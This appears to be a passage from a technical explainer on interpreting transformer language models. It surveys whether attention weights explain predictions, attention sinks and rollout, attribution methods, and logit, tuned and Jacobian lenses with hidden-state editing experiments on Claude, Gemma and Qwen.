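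A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words could add noise to τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement for the simple model and the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and both were generally much higher. Jain and Wallace also say that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the true importance of words, so weak agreement does not prove attention wrong.

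Their second set of tests changed the weights of a trained model while keeping everything else fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found many cases where the prediction barely moved, even though one word had originally held a large share. Then they searched for the most different weights $\alpha'$ that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

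The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of attention weights differ, from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. The limit $\epsilon$ on TVD was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum.

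In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 chance of being positive in both cases. The main exceptions were hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights did change those predictions, probably because a few words were such strong evidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without checking whether any trained attention layer would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so many sets of weights can give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without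 being the only one, so finding a second explanation does not make the first false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether binary classification models needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On the two news tasks, performance hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so the paper dropped those tasks as uninformative. It also trained the ordinary model from eight different random starting points to see how much the weights vary when nobody is deliberately searching for different ones. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences (SST) but varied widely on hospital records without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that a search could change them.

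Next, they trained a second model to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. Its loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Such models existed on all four remaining tasks. They matched the original's accuracy with an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51, although changing the weights generally cost more accuracy than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

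Finally, they used the weights to guide a simple model that processes each word in isolation. If the adversary's weights were as good an explanation as the original model's, they should guide the simple model equally well. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
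|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversary's weights were much worse guides than the trained weights on every task except anaemia, and they were worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter for a task. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a weight can mark a word that is useful for the task even if the original model didn't use it.

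Later work disputed what the adversaries showed. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that researchers can't tell whether an adversary has found a misleading explanation or a second valid one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and sentence inference, but the method did not produce different weights. The simplicity of classification tasks may therefore be part of the reason alternatives were easy to find.

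The two sides also asked somewhat different questions. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights inside the model whose prediction they wanted to explain, but that model might never produce the weights they used. Wiegreffe and Pinter used weights that a trained model does produce, but that model had different parameters and may have reached its predictions differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter still advise caution to anyone who wants to treat attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

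### Different weights with the same output

Most of this evidence comes from models with one attention layer directly before the prediction. Llama has 1,024 heads, and no single heatmap corresponds to the one Jain and Wallace tested, so their correlations don't apply directly. However, different attention weights can still have the same effect in Llama.

Suppose an attention head mixes three values, the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) give an output of 2, and so do weights of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). A heatmap of the first set highlights the two outer tokens and a heatmap of the second highlights the middle one, yet every later step receives the same number.

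Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a general version. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after the output matrix, so that weights $a$ produce the output $aT$. In a Llama head these rows span at most 128 dimensions. If the prompt has $n$ tokens and $n > 129$, there must be a nonzero vector $\tilde{a}$ with

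$$\tilde{a}T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0$$

Adding a multiple of $\tilde{a}$ to the weights changes neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights, which remains 1. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive if the multiple is small enough. Infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give the same output. For the last position of a 1,000-token prompt, the weights could vary in at least 871 independent directions without changing the head's output.

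Each run computes one definite set of weights, but heatmaps can differ in ways that don't change what the rest of the model receives. A head can also produce only some of the alternative weights in the proof. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof considers how a head uses its weights but ignores how it computes them, and argues that the size of the key vectors matters too. A Llama head calculates all its scores at a position from one query of 128 numbers, so on a long prompt it can't produce most of the alternatives.

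Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers still produce an output of 2, but they sum to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative that is also unique, but whose weights are positive and sum to 1.

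Effective attention is unique, but it depends only on the values and the head's output. It therefore cannot show whether the head attended to the middle token or to the outer two, which a reader of the heatmap would want to know.

### Large weights on small vectors

An attention weight also doesn't measure the length of the vector it multiplies. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a vector of length 0.1, the contribution has length 0.09. If it gives a weight of 0.1 to a vector of length 5, the contribution has length 0.5, which is more than five times as large, although a heatmap of the weights would rank the first vector higher.

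Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length, or norm, of each weighted vector. In the notation of the first section, position $j$ contributes

$$\lVert a_{i,j}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

They applied this to BERT, an older transformer in which each position can attend to both earlier and later ones, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give large weights to [SEP], a marker that separates passages, and to full stops and commas. These tokens contributed little when measured by norm. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector was −0.69, so the heads tended to give it more weight when its vector was shorter. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

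Vector length also correlated much more strongly with a word's rarity than attention weight did (0.75 compared with 0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths were also more accurate than weights for matching translated words to their originals.

Norms are easy to compute from open weights and correct an obvious mistake, but they don't measure direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. A long vector can also have no effect on the choice between "trumpet" and "piano" if it raises both logits equally or if later layers don't use it. A small norm in one head is reasonable evidence that a token contributed little through that head, but a large norm shows only that the head added something to the residual stream.

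### Attention sinks

Attention heads in decoder-only models such as Llama often give most of their weight to the first token, usually the start-of-text marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Katzy and colleagues had to put attention patterns on a logarithmic scale before training on them, because a few tokens with very large weights would otherwise have dominated.

A simple explanation for sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the prompt contains nothing the head can use, so the weight must go to some token. The first token is suitable because the causal mask lets every position attend to it. If the first token's value vector is short, a head can give that token nearly all the weight and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

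BERT's heads appear to use [SEP] in a similar way. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the attention weights on [SEP] did not affect BERT's predictions, and the norms they measured support the idea that attending to it does nothing. Brunner and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, finding that the peak of attention on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappears in effective attention.

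A sink can carry no relevant content and still be necessary for the computation. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to the start marker, 0.03 to "Davis" and 0.02 to "plays". If the marker is deleted and the other scores stay the same, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The head, which had contributed almost nothing, now adds 20 times as much of both words to the residual stream. This may change the prediction a lot, in which case a leave-one-out test would rate the marker as very important even though it carries no information about Miles Davis.

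Some recent open models give heads another way to do nothing. In the gpt-oss models, the learned term in the softmax denominator takes the place of a sink token:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{i,m})}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the scaled score and $b$ is a number that each head learns in training. With the scores from the first section (1, 3, 2 and 0) and $b = 6$, the total weight on the four words falls from 1 to about 0.07. "Davis" still has the largest weight of the four, but it is now 0.05 instead of 0.64. The recorded weights therefore show that the head was nearly inactive.

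Qwen3-Next's softmax attention layers multiply each head's output by gate values between 0 and 1, which they compute from the current hidden state. The attention weights still sum to 1, so a heatmap can show strong attention to a token even when the gate has removed nearly all of the head's output. To interpret attention in such a model, a researcher has to record the gate values as well.

### Mixing across layers

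A heatmap labels each column with one word, even where the hidden state already combines information from several. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the main problem in their recurrent models. If the vector at "was" already contains the sentiment of the whole review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" barely changes the prediction. Attention agreed much better with the other measures in their simpler model, whose vectors do not mix words.

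Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT on 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases. They calculated the gradient of each hidden state with respect to every input token and expressed the size of each gradient as a share of the total. After the first of 12 layers, the input token at the hidden state's own position had a median share of 30.6 per cent. This fell to 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after the last layer, where another token had the largest share at 30 per cent of positions.

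A simple linear map could still identify the original token from the last layer's hidden state 93 per cent of the time, so a hidden state can preserve which word it started from even when most of its sensitivity is to other words. The sensitivity figures come from gradients, which describe only small changes, and all these results come from a model without a causal mask. In Llama, which has one, the first position receives no information from other positions, and each later position can draw on all the positions before it.

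Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace attention back to the original words by multiplying the attention patterns of successive layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Suppose that in layer 1, "Davis" attends to "Miles" with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while "the" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "the" attends to "Davis" with weight 0.7 and to itself with weight 0.3. For "the" in layer 2, rollout assigns $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ to "Miles", 0.14 to "Davis" and 0.30 to "the", whereas the layer 2 heatmap alone would show a weight of 0 for "Miles".

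The usual version of attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the information that stays in place in the residual stream. This assumes that every head matters equally, that attention and the residual stream contribute half each, and that information moves in proportion to the weights. Rollout ignores the size and direction of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do. Its result is also the same for every candidate output token, so it cannot explain why the model preferred "trumpet" to "piano".

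Attention sinks make these assumptions especially damaging in decoder-only models. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share of the prediction that rollout assigns to it stays there. Suppose that in each of Llama's 32 layers every later position gives the first token an average weight of 0.2. Rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix, which halves this weight to 0.1. After 32 layers, the share left for all other tokens is $0.9^{32}$, or about 3 per cent. Rollout would therefore attribute about 97 per cent of the prediction to the start-of-text marker, which is the same in every prompt.

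### Attention compared with other attribution methods

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares rollout with several attribution methods, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. It uses BERT models trained on the SST and IMDB film reviews. The reference is leave-one-out, which hides one token at a time and records the change in the logit.

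Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working back to the words. At each attention step, a version called AttnLRP divides the score between the attention weights and the values, while CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and passes the whole score back through the values.

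You et al. also ran a removal test that does not use leave-one-out as its reference. It removes tokens from most to least important, and then in the reverse order. If the ranking is good, the model's output falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The test score is the difference between the two.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
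|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Rollout had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, though it did better than integrated gradients on the removal test. The CP-LRP result gives attention some support, because CP-LRP takes the recorded weights as given and uses them to set how much of the score each value vector receives. The weights can therefore be informative in combination with the values they multiply. You et al. did not test raw attention weights, and they caution that their results may not extend beyond BERT and the small networks they studied.

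The removal test also shows that leave-one-out is an imperfect reference. On IMDB, both versions of LRP scored more than twice as high as leave-one-out. One likely reason is repetition. If a long review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either word barely changes the prediction, so leave-one-out gives both words low importance even if the prediction depends on them together.

LRP is also flawed, because its explanations can depend on the order of a calculation even when the function and its output stay the same. You et al. give the example of the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which outputs 24. If a program multiplies the first two numbers first, AttnLRP's product rule assigns the inputs relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6.

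Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, attribute part of the difficulty to giving each word a single score. Many attribution methods implicitly treat the output as a sum of fixed amounts, one per word, but attention takes a weighted average. In a one-layer transformer without position information, the input "great great" produces the same output as "great", because the average of two identical vectors is the same vector. In an additive model, the second "great" would add as much as the first. Leemann and colleagues prove that such a transformer cannot represent any additive model, apart from trivial cases, and report that practical models with position information show the same mismatch. Their argument is less exact for prompts with a fixed start marker, because repeating a word then takes weight away from the marker and changes the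 average.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word $t$ two scores. The value $v(t)$ is the word's effect on its own, and the importance $s(t)$ determines how much it counts beside other words:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_i \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}\, v(t_i)$$

Here $F$ is the difference between the logits of two classes, such as a positive and a negative review. Suppose "great" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "film" has 0 for both. "Film" alone then scores 0, "great film" scores 2.64, and "great great film" scores 2.81. The first "great" adds 2.64 and the second adds only 0.17, so no single score for "great" could describe both steps.

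The importance score plays a role similar to an attention weight, and the value score supplies the information the heatmap omits. SLALOM obtains both scores by fitting this formula to the model's outputs on altered versions of the text, so a researcher can use it without recording any attention weights. Leemann and colleagues report that, in tests on synthetic and real data, SLALOM predicted the model's behaviour more accurately than competing approximations, or about as accurately with much less computation.

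## The view that hidden states can be read in the model's own vocabulary

A lens turns the 4,096 numbers of an intermediate hidden state into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. It is meant to make the information in the hidden state readable, including what an attention head took from each position, which attention patterns don't show. Researchers who favour lenses argue that these lists show what information the model is using before it answers, sometimes including words in neither the prompt nor the output.

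### The logit lens

The simplest lens dates from 2020, when a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist described the logit lens. It treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. For "Miles Davis plays the" in Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher could take the hidden state at "the" after layer 20, apply the model's final normalisation, multiply by the unembedding matrix and sort the 128,256 scores:

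$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_i^l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i^l)\, W_U\big)$$

Repeating this at every layer and position gives a grid of top words.

The method makes sense because the residual stream is a running sum, so the final hidden state is the intermediate one plus the updates $u_i^k$ from all later layers:

$$x_i^{32} = x_i^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{32} u_i^k$$

The logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero. This loses little if those layers mostly refine a prediction that already exists. On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readings converged fairly steadily on the final output. The underlying idea is that each layer makes a small update to a provisional prediction of the next token, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call iterative inference in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

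*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers examined, the top words were loose continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens can mislead when later layers use different coordinates from earlier ones. Suppose a model has two tokens in its vocabulary, "cat" and "dog", with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a middle layer the hidden state is (0, 2), and the later layers turn it into (2, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the lens applied at the middle layer computes a logit of 0 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", which gives "dog" a probability of $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 0.88$. The model's final output gives that probability to "cat" instead.

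If the later layers swap the entries for "dog" and "cat" on every prompt, the middle layer already represented "cat", but in a form that the unembedding matrix decodes as "dog". If they swap them only on this prompt, the model may have changed from "dog" to "cat", in which case the middle-layer reading was correct. A researcher can't distinguish these cases with a single reading.

### The tuned lens

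By 2023 the logit lens had failed on several models newer than GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next one. They also tested whether the lens favoured some tokens overall by comparing its average reading over many texts with the model's average final output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

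Their tuned lens adds a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_i^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(x_i^l A_l + b_l)$$

The matrix corrects for changes of coordinates. In the cat-and-dog example, a matrix that swaps the two entries turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens then gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. The vector stands in for the average of the skipped updates, which may be far from zero.

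Training leaves the model's own parameters alone and chooses $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p_i$:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_i^l)\big)\Big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so its training doesn't favor learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

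Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its readings consistently predicted text better. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with little or no loss. In a causal test, they removed the hidden-state directions that most affected the lens, which tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

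The tuned lens gives a good estimate of how early the final output becomes predictable. It is less suited to finding the intermediate steps, because its training penalises any prediction that differs from the final output.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced training with derivatives. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what a hidden state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final hidden state would change if one number in an intermediate hidden state changed slightly. The lens averages these tables and uses the result to convert the intermediate state:

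$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts},\ i,\ i' \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_{i'}^{L}}{\partial x_i^{l}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_l(x_i^l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(x_i^l J_l)\, W_U\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The average is over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling pretraining data, and over every starting position $i$ and end position $i' \ge i$. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

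Averaging over many texts separates what a hidden state tends to make the model say from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every text. It also raises the logit of "eight" by 5, but only in one text out of 100, a question about legs. The averages are 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

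Anyone can compute such a lens for an open-weight model. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 4,096 backward passes per passage of text, one for each number in the final hidden state, although software can run many of them at once. After that, each reading requires one extra matrix multiplication.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the lens on Claude, the company's family of closed models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. Coherent words appeared between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model, and in the last few layers the readings became predictions of the next token.

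In the middle layers, the J-lens sometimes showed the intermediate results of a calculation in order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, 42 followed slightly deeper in the model, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. *J-Space* reports a similar pattern on the open Gemma-3-4B for its spider prompt. "Spiders" entered the list at layer 21 and was at the top from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

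### Matching the output or finding the steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Sonnet 4.5 using six kinds of prompt. Each prompt required an intermediate idea that had a one-token name and appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the most intermediates on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-hop questions, which require finding one fact in order to look up another, and large for arithmetic and rhyming. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost none on two kinds of prompt.

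One prompt asked for a colour, and the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only word fragments in the earlier layers and "Mars" and "red" in the later ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the model.

The order reversed when the test was agreement with the model's final output. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they did not design the J-lens to anticipate the output. This is reasonable if the aim is to find intermediate steps, but it means that a good score on output prediction is no evidence that a lens can find those steps.

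They also found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the learned vector $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt. Better predictions at those layers therefore show little about what the model has computed from the text.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference by calling the tuned lens correlational and the J-lens causal. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove a result that complicates this contrast. Suppose the later output is a function $f$ of the hidden state $x$. If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve), then under mild conditions

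$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(x)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(x, f(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression of the later output on the hidden state. In that case, averaging derivatives and fitting correlations would produce the same matrix.

Two things limit how well this result applies to real models. Hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues derive an error term for the difference. The proof also treats the later output as a function of one hidden state, but that output depends on other positions too. If those positions vary with the hidden state, a regression will include their effects, whereas a derivative holds them fixed.

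### Editing Claude's hidden states

To test whether Claude uses an idea such as "spider", Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens for interventions. Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, the direction in the hidden state that the lens associates with that word. To replace "spider" with "ant", they put the two words' vectors into the rows of a matrix $V$, measured how much of each direction the hidden state $x$ contained, and exchanged the amounts:

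$$c = x V^{+}, \qquad x' = x + \big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big) V$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so the directions need not be perpendicular. If $x$ contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", $x'$ contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same.

They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and made this swap at every position, which changed its top answer from "8" to "6". They also tested 50 two-hop questions, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The swap changed the answer to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

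The "spider" vector might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

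Another test made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that asked for different facts about the same thing. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps of countries worked most reliably, and swaps of number words worked poorly. Most failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly present in the hidden state.

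Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than other parts of the hidden state by building a second representation of each intermediate without the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. A combination of 25 J-lens vectors typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of this representation's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values.

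This is strong evidence that Claude's answers depend on these directions. But some of the advantage comes from the method itself, because the lens is built from directions that affect the output on average.

They then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, possibly because the written steps replaced the deleted internal ones.

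In one experiment, the same readable word influenced some outputs but not others. Sonnet 4.5 was given eight passages that never named their language. For one passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings whichever task followed. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named French as the language and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that reports and flexible reasoning use the J-lens directions, while more automatic processing bypasses them. They compare this to global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes available to conscious thought in the brain, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

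### Results on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Claude, but Anthropic released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers J-lens readings of open models. Anthropic also published invited responses. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran one of the more detailed tests, on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B. Their swap, which differs from Anthropic's, removes the old word's component from a hidden state at one layer and one position, then adds a chosen multiple of that amount in the new word's direction. They compared this with copying the whole hidden state from a prompt that contained the new word, which sets a practical upper limit. With a multiple of 2, success at the best layer was as follows:

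| Task | J-lens swap | Copying the whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 88% |

At the layers where the J-lens did best on capitals and companies, swaps along the logit lens's directions succeeded only 2 per cent of the time for capitals and 16 per cent for companies. The logit lens did better when Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last position towards a chosen answer. Its direction worked for at least 90 per cent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, whereas the J-lens's direction did not reach that rate until layers 22 to 30. J-lens directions are better for changing the information that later positions use, while logit-lens directions are better for changing what the current position outputs.

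The two-hop questions gave higher rates. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens typically had the state among its top five words at the city's position from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Swapping one state for another there, with a multiple of 4, produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs. For cities outside the United States, swapping the country succeeded 98 per cent of the time. These figures are higher than Claude's, but they don't show that the lens works better on Gemma, because Zahedi and colleagues used stronger edits, chose the best layer and kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly.

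"Texas" was also readable at the last position of the Dallas prompt, from layer 23. Swapping it for "California" there made the model answer "California" rather than the state's capital, "Sacramento". Across all the American questions, a swap at the last position produced the new state's capital in at most 8 per cent of pairs. A grid of top words would show "Texas" in both places, although the model seems to work out the capital only from the copy at "Dallas".

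The order in which words appear can mislead as well. In 77 per cent of the non-American questions, the capital appeared at the last position in the same layer as the country or an earlier one. This would fit a memorised link from city to capital that skips the country. But swapping the country at the city's position redirected nearly every answer. One possible explanation is that Gemma can use the country when an edit makes it prominent, even if it normally relies on the memorised link.

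Zahedi and colleagues also looked for answers that were readable before the model wrote any reasoning. Among questions that Gemma answered correctly after reasoning step by step, the J-lens ranked the answer first somewhere in the prompt for 92 per cent of single-fact questions and 5 per cent of puzzles about putting objects in order. A plausible wrong answer ranked first for at most 5 per cent of the single-fact questions, so the lens was not just picking up the expected type of answer. But they made no edits in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the early answer influenced the final one.

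Yan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to examine which pairs of positions contribute most to the J-lens average. They measured each pair by the squared size of its Jacobian:

$$E_l(i, i') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial x_{i'}^{L}}{\partial x_i^{l}} \right\rVert^2$$

A small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some linked a position to itself or a close neighbour. Yan and colleagues call these short horizons because they concern what the model is about to say. Others, which they call sparse concepts, involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

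They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and scored it in two ways. The first score is the number of layers, counting back from the output, at which the top word matched the true next token. The second is the number of cells in the grid of layers and positions where a known intermediate was among the top ten words. The table gives averages over the six kinds of task that Gurnee and colleagues used.

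| Position pairs in the average | Layers matching the next token | Cells showing the intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Each position with itself | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the strongest 20 per cent made intermediates more visible on average, but the count fell slightly on two-hop questions. Removing the links from each position to itself lowered both scores, so the two kinds of reading are not separate. Yan and colleagues had expected the sparse concepts to remain. They describe the work as still in progress, and a higher count doesn't show that the model uses the extra words.

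Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the J-lens to open models that take images as well as text. They found that in several model families, the question affected which concepts were readable and editing those concepts could redirect answers.

### What a list of words leaves out

Every lens returns a ranked list, even for a hidden state it can't decode. "Spider" near the top looks convincing partly because the reader already knows the question is about spiders. Controls help with this. In the Dallas experiment, the name of a U.S. state from another question never entered the top five at the city's position. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of some readings from Claude's middle layers and haven't measured how often this happens.

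The lists also contain only single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Even common words can be split. Huang and Wang note that one Qwen model's tokenizer treats "bicycle" as one token after a space but otherwise splits it into "b" and "icycle". They represent each concept by a set of tokens instead of one, and their edits generally had stronger effects as the sets grew. Gurnee and colleagues have also derived vectors for longer phrases, though they expect others can improve on their method.

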